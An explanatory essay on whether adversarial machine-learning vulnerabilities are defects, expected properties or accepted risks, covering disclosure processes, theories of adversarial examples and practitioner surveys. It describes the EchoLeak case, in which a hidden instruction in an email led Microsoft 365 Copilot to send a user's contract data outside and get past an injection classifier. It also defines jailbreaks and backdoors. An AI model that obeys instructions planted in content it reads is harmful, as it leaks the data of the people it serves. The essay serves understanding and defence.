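# How Machine Learning Practitioners Classify Adversarial Vulnerabilities: Defect, Expected Property or Accepted Risk

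## The three classifications and the terms they depend on

Machine learning systems take their behaviour from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote, and attackers can exploit this. Black and white stickers on a road sign can make a vision system misread the sign. A few sentences on a web page can redirect a chatbot that reads the page. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace early instances to a 1988 paper and to attacks on spam filters in 2004 in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST. The attacks are well documented, but practitioners, the people who build, deploy and secure these systems at work, disagree about whether the vulnerabilities are defects to repair, expected properties of the technology or risks to live with.

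An example shows why the choice of classification matters. A company gives its staff an assistant built on a large language model, a model that learned from huge amounts of text and answers in text. Each morning an employee asks it to summarise her mailbox. A stranger sends her an email with a paragraph in white type on a white background. She can't see the paragraph, but the assistant processes it along with everything else. The paragraph is an instruction to collect recent messages about contracts and send them to an outside address, and the assistant does so. Nobody stole a password and no program crashed. A researcher who has reproduced the attack on her own account reports it to the vendor.

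This happened to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes how a single crafted email led the assistant to leak data without any click by the victim. The attack had to get past a Microsoft classifier meant to catch planted instructions. According to Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about this class of attack, Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft had rolled out the fix by June.

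### Three ways to handle one report

If the vendor's staff classify the mailbox report as a **defect**, the vendor is responsible for repairing it. The report normally gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, a public number that lets everyone refer to the same flaw. The work is finished when a fix is in place and the reported attack no longer succeeds. Microsoft treated EchoLeak as a defect. Its advisory rated the flaw critical, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*, and the flaw became CVE-2025-32711. Customers had nothing to install because Copilot runs as a hosted service. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used the flaw maliciously.

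Under the second classification, **expected property**, the researcher is told that language models act on the text they process and that this one behaved normally. No fault is recorded, so nobody is responsible for a repair, no identifier is issued, and the matter ends with the reply. Whoever designs the application around the model becomes responsible for preventing harm. Vassilev and colleagues offer these designers advice consistent with this view. Because current defences do not stop every technique, designers may assume that injection attacks will be possible wherever a model is exposed to untrusted content, and can split the work among several models with different permissions.

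**Accepted risk** differs from this in that somebody admits the harm. The vendor's product manager, or the customer's head of security, acknowledges that a stranger's email might extract private data but keeps the assistant running, perhaps with a confirmation step before it sends anything, and is responsible for that decision. People accept risks whether or not the flaw has an identifier. The decision stands until someone reopens it, for example because the company has connected the assistant to its payroll files. No general standard sets how much risk is tolerable. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend a level because it depends too much on the application.

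In *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, Musser, Lohn and colleagues (2023) expected it to become common for developers and deployers to leave systems with known vulnerabilities online if nobody can fully patch a model. Their report came out of a July 2022 workshop of security staff, machine learning researchers, lawyers and officials. It distinguishes remediation, which removes the underlying vulnerability, from mitigation, which lowers the risk but leaves the vulnerability in place.

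The three classifications can overlap. Musser and colleagues advise readers to assume that AI models have "inherent vulnerabilities" that are hard or impossible to patch, a phrase that combines the first two. In the mailbox case, all three can apply at once, each to a different thing. The model's tendency to follow planted instructions may be an expected property. The product that lets those instructions trigger an outgoing message may have a defect. The customer who keeps using the product after the fix, knowing that some other wording may still work, has accepted a risk. Two practitioners who seem to contradict each other may therefore be talking about different things. They do disagree when one wants the vendor to change the product and the other thinks there is nothing to change.

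### Weakness, vulnerability and security policy

Security engineers already use two of the terms these classifications depend on, "weakness" and "vulnerability". The non-profit MITRE maintains a catalogue of weaknesses called the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). MITRE's *New to CWE* defines a weakness as a type of flaw, a condition in a component that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to vulnerabilities. The first half of the definition in the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) describes a vulnerability as an exploitable case of one or more weaknesses in a particular product, with harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. "Language models follow instructions found in data" would be a candidate weakness, and "this assistant mails out contracts when a stranger's email asks for them" a candidate vulnerability.

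One level further down, CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of vulnerabilities, distinguishes a product from its deployed instances, much as one distinguishes a car model from an individual car. A vendor repairs the product, whereas a customer who accepts a risk usually does so for her own instance.

The second half of the CVE definition causes more trouble. It describes a vulnerability as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". MITRE's *CWE Glossary* defines a policy as the set of valid behaviours for a product in operation, and adds that it is generally implicit in the code or in the programmer's assumptions. The glossary also defines a *control sphere* as the resources and behaviours available to one actor, or to a group of actors under the same restrictions. The edge of a control sphere is close to what vendors call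 a security boundary, a line between users, data or privileges that they promise the product will enforce.

The definition is harder to apply to the mailbox than it first appears. The stranger is allowed only to put a message in the inbox, yet his text set off an action that only the employee should be able to start. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that the EchoLeak researchers made a similar argument, that an email from an unprivileged sender should have no way to reach privileged data. But that policy may not be written down anywhere. A vendor who never promised to separate an email's contents from the user's commands can deny that anyone crossed a boundary. The definition alone won't settle the dispute, because an implicit policy is whatever people can agree that the designers assumed.

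Two more entries in the glossary fit the case closely. MITRE reserves "insufficient" for security properties that vary in strength on a sliding scale, where the acceptable level depends on context and risk tolerance. It contrasts these with the buffer overflow, where a program writes past the end of its allotted memory, which is wrong in every context. A model's resistance to planted instructions seems much closer to the sliding scale. The glossary also discourages the popular label "business logic", which people apply to problems that only someone with knowledge of the domain can tell from legitimate behaviour. Sending an email is legitimate behaviour for an email assistant, and no automatic scan of the code would flag it.

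### The attacks

The oldest of the attack types is also the one with an exact definition. Let $f$ be a classifier and $x$ an input, such as an image written as a list of pixel values, to which $f$ gives the correct label $y$. A change $\delta$ turns $x$ into an **adversarial example** if

$$\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad f(x+\delta) \neq y.$$

The first condition keeps the change small and the second makes the output wrong. The subscript $p$ specifies how size is measured. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, list the three usual measures: $L_0$ counts the altered pixels, $L_2$ is the straight-line distance between the two images, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single coordinate. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an $L_\infty$ limit of $\varepsilon = 0.03$ lets an attacker shift every pixel, but none by more than 3% of the range.

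An older formulation leaves out $\varepsilon$ and searches for the smallest change that produces a different label. The size of that smallest change is the model's robustness at the point $x$,

$$\rho(f,x) = \inf\{\|\delta\|_p : f(x+\delta) \neq f(x)\}.$$

An adversarial example exists within the limit if $\varepsilon$ is larger than $\rho(f,x)$, but not if it is smaller. Whether a model fails at $x$ therefore depends partly on the choice of $\varepsilon$, which is a mathematical form of MITRE's sliding scale. There are several competing explanations for why $\rho(f,x)$ is so often tiny.

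Whether a change is small matters less for security than the definition suggests. Serban and colleagues point out that in most settings no human checks the inputs, so a spammer can rewrite a whole message if that gets it through. Field evidence supports this. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial phishing-page detector that found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, with no sign of the optimisation methods common in the research literature.

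In **data poisoning**, the attacker controls part of the training data and uses it to shape what the model learns. In one variant, called a backdoor, the model gives the output the attacker wants when the input contains a chosen pattern, such as a small square of white pixels, and behaves normally otherwise.

In **model extraction**, an attacker steals details of a model's architecture or parameters by sending many queries and studying the answers. Extraction can succeed without the model misbehaving, so it falls outside *model manipulation*, an umbrella term for adversarial examples, poisoning, jailbreaks and prompt injection.

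A **jailbreak** is input from a user who wants the model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. The user may set up a role-play or encode the request in a form that the model can read but its safety training did not cover.

**Prompt injection** overrides an application's instructions. It works because the application combines its own instructions and untrusted text in a single prompt. In *direct* injection, the user types the overriding text, perhaps to reveal the hidden instructions or to misuse a tool connected to the model. In *indirect* injection, a third party plants the text in something the model will process for a user, who is often the victim. The mailbox attack is an indirect injection.

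Definitions of jailbreaking vary, even among governments. NIST's taxonomy defines a jailbreak as a user's attack on restrictions placed on the model's output. UK government guidance updated in March 2026, *AI Insights*, describes jailbreaking as a broader attempt to bypass a model's ethical constraints and safety mechanisms, and prompt injection as manipulation of its output or an attempt to gain unauthorised access. Using role-play to get forbidden text from a chatbot is a jailbreak under both definitions, but the UK wording could make it a prompt injection as well. Comparing counts of jailbreaks from two organisations therefore requires checking which definition each used.

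### How an ordinary vulnerability gets fixed

The expectations behind the defect classification come from conventional software. For example, a file server might be meant to confine guests to one directory but let them read files elsewhere if they type a specially formed path. In coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds this flaw first reports it privately to the vendor, with steps to reproduce it, and publishes after a fix or a deadline. Some researchers report through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for valid reports. NIST lists several published guidelines for coordinated disclosure, including the international standard ISO/IEC 29147.

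The vendor's staff then triage the report. They reproduce the behaviour, decide whether the report is valid, rate its severity and pass it to the team that maintains the code. Many vendors rate severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, on which EchoLeak scored 9.3 out of 10.

If the flaw is a vulnerability, a CVE Numbering Authority assigns the identifier. Many of these authorities are vendors, and the authority with the most fitting scope, usually the vendor of the affected product, gets the first opportunity to assign. The CVE Program also asks other authorities to agree when a supplier determines that its own product has a vulnerability. The vendor's triage desk thus has considerable influence over the public record. Two of the program's rules bear on the mailbox report. The first is that behaviour with no security impact should not count as a vulnerability, but a vendor whose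 assistant has leaked contracts can't rely on that rule. The second is that the ability to get around an "inherently imperfect" detection technique should not normally count either, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. A researcher therefore has a stronger case if she shows where the data went than if she shows only that her email got past a filter.

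The vendor then writes a patch, which for the file server might be a few lines that check the path. The researcher usually stays silent under an embargo until an agreed date, when the vendor publishes an advisory, the CVE record appears, and customers update their servers. After the update, the same request fails every time, and everyone can agree that the work is finished.

AI products are eligible for this route. In *Expected Impact of the CNA Rules 4.0*, an episode of the We Speak CVE podcast, CVE Board members describe the assignment of identifiers as technology neutral. Most of the 2022 workshop's participants also thought the existing processes were broad enough for many AI vulnerabilities. Patching is harder. Musser and colleagues note that a model's vulnerabilities arise from a complex interaction between training data and training algorithm, so there may be no faulty line of code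 to correct. Retraining can be expensive, can fail to remove the problem, and can make the model worse at its normal work. They also report deep uncertainty about what counts as a vulnerability. For example, a person who wears sunglasses in front of a face recognition camera alters the input and degrades the result, but few would call that an attack.

### Who does the classifying

Four groups with different jobs handle a case like the mailbox report. *Model builders* train and tune the model. Musser and colleagues observe that the incentives in industry and academia favour small gains on performance measures. For this group, a security fix that reduces accuracy has an obvious drawback. *Security engineers* protect a product or a company's own deployment of it. They know the process from report to patch well, but many security teams lack the machine learning expertise to recognise an attack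 on a model, and the workshop's report warns organisations against assigning them this work without training and resources.

*Vendor triage staff* decide on individual reports under written rules about what is in scope, so their verdicts may reflect the rules more than anyone's view of the technology. *Outside researchers*, who work at universities, at security firms or independently, find many of the flaws but cannot fix them. The classification determines whether they get an identifier to cite and, if the vendor runs a bounty, whether they get paid.

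## Why adversarial examples exist, and whether that makes them a flaw

The cause of adversarial examples matters a great deal for what a repair would require, but less for whether anyone is obliged to make one. If careless training produces them, someone should train more carefully. If they come from the data or from the geometry of large inputs, there may be nothing to repair. Researchers have proposed causes of both kinds, mostly for image classifiers, but *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) reports no consensus on the basic mechanism.

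### Many small changes that add up

The first guesses blamed overfitting, where a model learns accidents of its training set, and the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the networks are too linear. Their argument is easiest to follow for a classifier that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and decides by whether the total is above or below zero. If $w$ is the list of weights, a change $\delta$ to the input $x$ has this effect on the score:

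$$w^\top(x+\delta) = w^\top x + w^\top\delta.$$

Suppose an attacker may change each input by at most $\varepsilon$. The largest increase comes from raising every input that has a positive weight and lowering every input that has a negative one. To lower the score, the attacker does the reverse. Each input then contributes $\varepsilon$ times the size of its weight. With $n$ inputs and an average weight size of $m$, the score shifts by

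$$\varepsilon \cdot m \cdot n.$$

If $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $m = 0.1$ and $n = 1{,}000$, each input moves the score by only 0.001, but the total shift is 1. An image that scored 0.8, on the correct side of zero, would then score −0.2. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, and with equal-sized weights they would typically move the score by about 0.03. With $\varepsilon$ fixed, the shift grows with the number of inputs. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so the same average weight would allow a shift of about 150.

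Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers keep deep networks close to linear because this makes them easier to train. They tested the idea with a deliberately crude attack that treats the network as linear. It calculates how the training error changes with each pixel, then moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases the error. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the altered handwritten digits were still readable, but a network misclassified 89.4% of them. Networks of that type misclassify about 1% of ordinary digits. The error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% for a simple linear classifier that tells 3s from 7s, where the argument is exact.

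The linear account has not held up well as a literal description of deep networks. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) called it the generally accepted explanation at the time, but argued that adversarial examples arise because the decision boundary tilts until it lies very close to the data. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear account directly. A common type of network consists of many linear pieces joined together. If the account were right, an image and its adversarial version should lie on the same piece, but they didn't, and the network was more non-linear in the attack's direction than in a random one. This rules out the literal version of the account, but the crude attack does work, so the accumulation of many small pushes is probably still part of the explanation.

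Goodfellow and colleagues called adversarial vulnerability a flaw and treated knowledge of it as "an opportunity to fix it". They compared the classifiers to a Potemkin village, convincing on ordinary inputs but exposed as a fake on unusual ones. They also pointed out that a large enough network can represent a function that resists these attacks, but that standard training does not optimize for one. Their paper thus contains the main premise of the expected-property view, that the behaviour follows from what developers train for, alongside the conclusion that it should be fixed.

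### Useful patterns that people can't see

The best-known argument that adversarial examples are an expected property comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. A feature in their sense is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the animal in it is. With labels $y$ of +1 or −1, a feature is *useful* if it correlates with the label on average,

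$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] > 0,$$

and *robust* if the correlation survives the worst change that the attacker may make to each image,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0.$$

Standard training rewards a classifier only for predicting labels accurately. If a faint texture predicts "cat" as well as ears do, the classifier will use both, even if an attacker can reverse the texture with changes nobody would notice. On this view, the classifier has correctly learned a real statistical pattern that people happen not to use.

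To test this, Ilyas and colleagues took an image, say of a dog, and chose a different class as the target, such as cat. They added a tiny perturbation that made an ordinary classifier misclassify it as a cat, and then labelled the image "cat". To a person, the result looks like a mislabelled dog. They built a training set this way, trained a new classifier on it from scratch, and tested it on untouched images with correct labels. If the perturbations were meaningless noise, the new classifier should have learned nothing about real cats.

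In one training set the target class was random, and in the other it depended on the original class, so every dog might be labelled "cat". The second is the harder test because everything visible in the image now points to the wrong answer. The images came from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and Restricted ImageNet, larger photographs sorted into a few broad animal groups. The table gives accuracy on the untouched test images.

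| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, target fixed by original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

A classifier trained only on perturbed images with labels that looked wrong scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10%. The perturbations must therefore have carried information about the real classes.

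One objection to the random-label version is that a perturbation towards "cat" might add a faint trace of something visibly cat-like, so the classifier would be learning from robust features. Goh (2019) found in *Robust Feature Leakage* that this could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of an accuracy of 88%. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied on behalf of the original team in *Discussion and Author Responses* that the fixed-target version controls for this, since a tiny change cannot reverse a robust feature that already points to the wrong label. That seems right, so most of the support for the argument comes from the lower accuracies in the last row.

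In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images so that only the features used by a robust model remained informative, then trained a new classifier in the ordinary way. This classifier had good accuracy and considerable resistance to attack. Since the training method hadn't changed, the data must have some role in the vulnerability.

The account also explains why an adversarial example made for one model often fools another. Models that learn from similar data pick up similar fragile patterns. Results from five network designs supported this explanation. The original model's adversarial examples more often fooled the designs that had learned more from the relabelled images.

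### Adversarial examples that are only bugs

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that adversarial examples can also be "bugs", meaning aberrations in one trained classifier that do not reflect anything in the data. He trained a target network on CIFAR-10 and ten more networks of the same design from different random starting points. The usual attack changes an image to make the target network favour the wrong class. Nakkiran's attack also pushed the other ten networks towards the right class, which should remove any pattern that all the networks had learned from the data.

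His images fooled the target network 98.6% of the time, close to the usual attack's 99.6%, but they fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the usual attack. He then repeated the relabelling experiment. In his setup, the new classifier reached 23.7% accuracy on real test images when it was trained on images from the usual attack, but only 2.5% when it was trained on his. The second result is well below guessing because his perturbations contained nothing to learn, so the classifier learned to match the visible content to the wrong labels, such as dogs to "frog".

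Nakkiran also built a simple problem in which the data contain no fragile pattern. Each image is entirely black or entirely white, apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule separates the two classes and withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. He trained a deep network on 10,000 of these images until it fitted nearly every one, including those with wrong labels. A change of 0.01 per pixel was then enough to flip the network's classification of almost every test image. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust, so the vulnerability in this case comes from overfitting and can be prevented by stopping training sooner.

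Engstrom and colleagues, who wrote the original paper, accepted all of this. They listed "Adversarial examples cannot be bugs" among the claims they had never meant to make, despite what their paper's title suggests. They meant that removing bugs would not be enough, because attacks can still exploit patterns that models rely on for accuracy. They also noted that Nakkiran's examples do not transfer to other models and that a new classifier trained on them learns nothing. This fits their theory that adversarial examples transfer because different models learn the same patterns.

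So both kinds exist, and the difference matters for security. An attacker who can't inspect a vendor's model can prepare the attack on a substitute and hope that it transfers. Examples built on shared patterns suit this method, whereas Nakkiran's construction requires access to the target's internals. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* notes that transfer is hard to explain by comparison with ordinary software. Different image classifiers often fail on the same inputs in the same way, but hastily written programs by different people usually don't. The comparison could explain only why a network found by crude optimisation misbehaves on untested inputs, much as a hastily written program that passes its tests has bugs elsewhere.

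### Are the patterns real?

A pattern in an image can predict the label without being a property of the object pictured. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher of science Buckner (2020) explores this possibility, starting with a puzzle by Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future date and blue after it. Every emerald examined so far fits "green" and "grue" equally well, so we can't use the evidence alone to decide which word to use in predictions. W. V. Quine's answer was that evolution shaped people to notice similarities that had proved useful to their ancestors. A neural network has no such history. The similarities it relies on may differ from ours and still predict well, and Buckner suggests that some sciences, such as the study of protein folding, may come to depend on features that people cannot grasp.

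Buckner adds artifacts as a third possibility, beyond error and insight. A lens flare in a photograph, for example, comes from the camera and not from a bright disc in the scene. It can help someone work out where the sun was, but scientists normally still want to recognise and discount it. He argues that nobody yet has a theory that separates the artifacts of deep learning from real features that people overlook.

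This weakens the argument that nothing is wrong because the patterns are useful. The relabelling experiment shows that the perturbations carry predictive information, but not that this information describes the animals rather than the way networks process pictures of them. Buckner also cites a study by Zhou and Firestone in which people guessed, well above chance, which labels machines would give to nonsense images. The patterns in at least some kinds of attack may therefore not be entirely "incomprehensible to humans".

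### A side effect of packing too much into a network

One candidate for such an artifact, proposed in work from 2025 and 2026, is *superposition*. A network represents more features than it has internal dimensions, so it has to store them in overlapping directions, and activating one feature slightly activates others. Most features are absent from any given image, so this interference stays small on ordinary inputs. An attacker can activate many unrelated features a little at once, so that their interference adds up on the feature the attacker wants to change. The arithmetic resembles Goodfellow's sum of small pushes, but the small terms come from overlap inside the network.

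Gorton and Lewis tested this in a toy network that squeezes 100 features into 20 internal units and then reconstructs them. In such a network, they could measure the overlap between features exactly and control it by varying how often each feature was absent. More overlap generally brought more vulnerability, except for a marked dip where the network stored features in opposite pairs. The link also ran the other way, since training the toy networks on attacked inputs reduced the overlap. In ResNet18, a real image network, they could measure overlap only indirectly, by how well a second network could break its activity down into separate features. That worked better for robust versions of ResNet18, which suggests less overlap. They could not change the overlap in ResNet18 to see whether robustness changed as a result.

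Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, found that superposition is enough to create vulnerability in synthetic settings, and that successful attacks on image classifiers have the structure this mechanism predicts. They present the mechanism as a complement to explanations based on the data. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) proposes a different geometric cause, the very high dimensionality of the set of inputs that a network assigns to one concept. It suggests that removing adversarial examples may require reducing this dimensionality.

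If superposition is a main cause, classifying adversarial examples as either bugs or features looks too narrow. Gorton and Lewis can explain the relabelling result without assuming that the photographs contain invisible patterns, because a perturbation would carry mixed traces of circuits that help the network recognise real objects. The vulnerability wouldn't require a training mistake either, since overlap lets a small network do more. Fixing it would then reduce the network's capacity. This is still a hypothesis about large models, and the strongest evidence for it comes from small ones.

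### When accuracy rules out robustness

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that for some data, no classifier can be both accurate and robust. In their example, the label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One input, $x_1$, equals the label with probability $p$, here 95%, and its opposite otherwise. Each of the other $d$ inputs is noise with standard deviation 1 around a mean of $\eta y$, where $\eta$ is small. Each of these inputs predicts the label only weakly, but averaging them cancels most of the noise. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, the average has the correct sign more than 99% of the time. A classifier must use these weak inputs to exceed 95% accuracy.

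Now let an attacker change every input by up to $\varepsilon \ge 2\eta$, which is 0.06 in this example. That is enough to move the mean of each faint input from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$, so that together they look exactly as they would if the label were the opposite one. The same change hardly affects $x_1$, which sits at +1 or −1. Let $\delta$ now stand for the classifier's error rate on unmodified data. The theorem is that any classifier with standard accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has robust accuracy, meaning accuracy under the worst permitted change, of at most

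$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

With $p = 0.95$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the bound is $19 \times 0.01 = 0.19$, so a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary data can be at most 19% accurate under attack.

One can check the figure without the formula. On ordinary data, $x_1$ and the faint inputs indicate different labels in 5% of cases, and $x_1$ is wrong in all of them, so a classifier with only 1% errors can follow $x_1$ in at most a fifth of these cases. After the attack, $x_1$ and the faint inputs differ in 95% of cases, but $x_1$ is now right. The classifier can't distinguish these cases from the earlier ones, so it still follows $x_1$ at most a fifth of the time, which adds at most 19 percentage points (a fifth of 95%) to its accuracy under attack. In the remaining 5% of cases, every input indicates the wrong label, and a classifier could get those right only by making more errors on ordinary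 data.

In this example, a classifier with 96% standard accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy, while one that uses only $x_1$ gets 95% on both. Compared with a classifier that has 99% standard accuracy, the $x_1$ classifier loses four points of standard accuracy and gains at least 76 points of robust accuracy. More training data would not remove this trade-off, because it comes from the data distribution itself.

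The theorem applies only if no robust input is perfectly reliable ($p < 1$) and the attacker can shift all the faint inputs by at least twice their mean. We can't tell directly whether real photographs meet these conditions. Tsipras and colleagues offer some evidence that they do. On full training sets, models trained to resist attacks lost standard accuracy, although on small sets of handwritten digits the same training improved it. One objection is that people seem to be both accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score below machines on some benchmarks, perhaps because people ignore brittle features that the machines use.

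Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar constructed problem that leads to a very different conclusion. Many classifiers solve it perfectly, and one of them is also perfectly robust. Standard training finds an accurate but fragile classifier, and only robust training finds the robust one. A developer facing that problem can get robustness without giving up accuracy, so the fragile model is worse. Explaining its fragility as a consequence of the training objective amounts to saying that the developer left a requirement out of the objective.

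*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) tries to resolve the conflict between accuracy and robustness. It points out that a model can improve its accuracy on a fixed distribution by using any predictive correlation, but to be robust it must ignore the correlations that change with circumstances. It recommends relying on features that cause the outcome. This makes sense for a medical record with a dozen well-understood entries, but it is harder to apply to an image, where nobody can easily say which pixels cause the outcome.

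### What the inevitability proofs leave out

A stronger form of the expected-property view is that no classifier can avoid adversarial examples. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) proves something close to this under specific conditions. It treats an image as a point in a cube with one dimension per pixel value, each running from 0 to 1. In high dimensions, a region that fills half the cube is close to nearly every other point. So if the images a classifier does not label "cat" fill at least half the cube, a small change is enough to move most "cat" images out of that class.

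For any class that the classifier assigns to no more than half the cube, the result is this. Draw a random image of that class. With probability at least

$$1 - U_c\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon},$$

the classifier either gets it wrong already or has an adversarial example within straight-line distance $\varepsilon$. The number $U_c$ is the highest density that the class reaches anywhere in the cube. It equals 1 if the images of the class spread evenly over the whole cube, and it grows as they bunch together.

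The strength of the guarantee depends heavily on $U_c$. Images of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours have 3,072 dimensions, so opposite corners of the cube are about 55 apart. With $U_c = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the formula implies that more than 99.9% of images are at risk from a tiny change. If a class instead fills only a smaller cube with half the side length, its density is $2^{3072}$, and the formula gives no guarantee until $\varepsilon$ passes about 18. A change that large equals moving every pixel value by a third of its full range, which anyone would notice. Real images are also concentrated, since neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. Where the formula gives no guarantee, it doesn't prove that an attack must exist, though the classifier may still be vulnerable.

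Shafahi and colleagues describe several ways around this limit. A classifier can answer "don't know" for most of the cube, although an attacker could still alter images to get that answer and make the system useless. Adversarial examples might exist but be too hard to compute. Under the common $L_\infty$ measure, which limits the change to each pixel, the bound for the cube is mostly uninformative for large images. The researchers conclude that the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable is "ill-posed", because the limit depends on the data, the attacker's strength and how changes are measured.

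One of their experiments supports the defect view. They enlarged handwritten digits by turning each pixel into a block of identical pixels, and ordinary classifiers for the larger images were much easier to fool. They prove that enlargement doesn't change the best achievable robustness if the size of the adversarial change is scaled to match, so they attribute the extra fragility to weak training. They then compared the enlarged digits (3,136 dimensions) with CIFAR-10 photographs (3,072 dimensions). Classifiers were far more vulnerable on the photographs, even after training against attacks, which suggests that the complexity of the images matters more than their number of dimensions.

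Other researchers have sometimes read these proofs too broadly. *Adversarial robustness via stochastic regularization of neural activation sensitivity* (2020) called it "safe to assume" that the input spaces of all machine learning classifiers contain adversarial examples. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) had already noted that natural images of cats may be a tiny and untypical part of what a network would classify as a cat. If they all sit far from the edge of that region, the geometry doesn't explain why attackers can turn them into adversarial examples so easily. A review of earlier work in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) says that even a perfect classifier has adversarial examples under bounded densities on the cube, but that they are not inevitable if each class is concentrated enough.

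### From cause to classification

The premises of the expected-property argument are often true of classifiers, but its conclusion, that a model sensitive to small changes works as specified and has no flaw, doesn't follow from them. The premises are roughly that the developer trained the model to be accurate on data like its training data, that it is accurate on such data, and that its sensitivity follows from the way it achieves that accuracy.

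The training objective is only one specification, and the developer chose it. MITRE's definition of a policy refers to the valid behaviours of a *product in operation*, which may include requirements that no one wrote into the training procedure. For comparison, the C programming language does not check for buffer overflows. This is an expected property that helps make C fast, and nobody asks for a security patch to C because of it. But a file server written in C that lets a stranger overwrite its memory still has a vulnerability, and its vendor has to fix it.

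The same distinction between component and product applies to classifiers. Two companies might use the same image model, one to sort family photographs into albums and the other to detect fake bank login pages. The model is sensitive to small changes in both products. The album company has promised nothing about photographs that users deliberately alter, so "expected property" seems a good answer to a report. The second company sells protection against people who alter web pages to avoid detection. If a fake page gets through because its logo is slightly cropped, the model's accuracy on unaltered pages is not an adequate answer, because the customer paid for protection against altered ones. Whether that failure is a defect depends on how well the company said the detector would work, but the company can't excuse it by pointing to the model's training objective.

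The theorems limit what a vendor can honestly promise. If a road-sign reader's data resembled the construction by Tsipras and colleagues, no vendor could deliver 99% standard accuracy together with 50% robust accuracy, and falling short of that would not show poor workmanship. The vendor would still have to choose between something like 99% standard accuracy with 19% robust accuracy, and 95% on both. Choosing the first option without telling anyone would be a poor design decision for a product used on roads where strangers can put stickers on signs. A customer could reasonably call that a defect, even though the model behaves as the mathematics predicts.

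Showing that a vulnerability comes from a bug also doesn't establish that it is a defect. In the research debate, "bug" refers to the origin of a behaviour, but a vendor's process uses "defect" for something that someone has a duty to repair. Nakkiran's overfitted network has a bug by any ordinary standard, and better training removes it. If the network runs in a sealed factory where nobody can alter the images, though, the bug may never give an attacker anything to exploit.

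The expected-property view is most convincing for classifiers in general. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes adversarial vulnerability as a "systematic and widespread property" of deep learning rather than an isolated implementation issue, and the transfer of adversarial examples between models supports this. That makes it a reasonable candidate for what MITRE calls a weakness. Whether a particular product also has a vulnerability depends on who can reach its inputs and what the vendor promised to prevent. For classifiers, that promise is often vague. A promise of "robust" detection means little until the vendor specifies how large a change or which attacks the product should withstand, and how often it may fail.

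## What practitioners say in interviews and surveys

*Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) quotes a machine learning engineer who told interviewers from Microsoft, "I don't expect any system to be immune from spoofing." The engineer then asked for something close to a specification, covering confidence levels, expected performance, failure modes and the worst possible outcome if someone fooled the system. The engineer accepts the premise of the expected-property view, that attacks will sometimes work, but a vendor who replied only that the model was behaving normally would not have answered any of those questions.

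Most of the evidence on how practitioners classify model manipulation consists of remarks they made about something else. None of the studies below describes asking people to choose between defect, expected property and accepted risk, so any classification is an inference. Two studies come close. In *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022) sorted interview passages under 77 labels, one of which marks people who see attacks on models as a feature and not a bug or security issue. The paper doesn't report how many participants received that label. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), survey respondents could explain in their own words why an attack mattered to them, and six called adversarial examples relevant but not a security issue.

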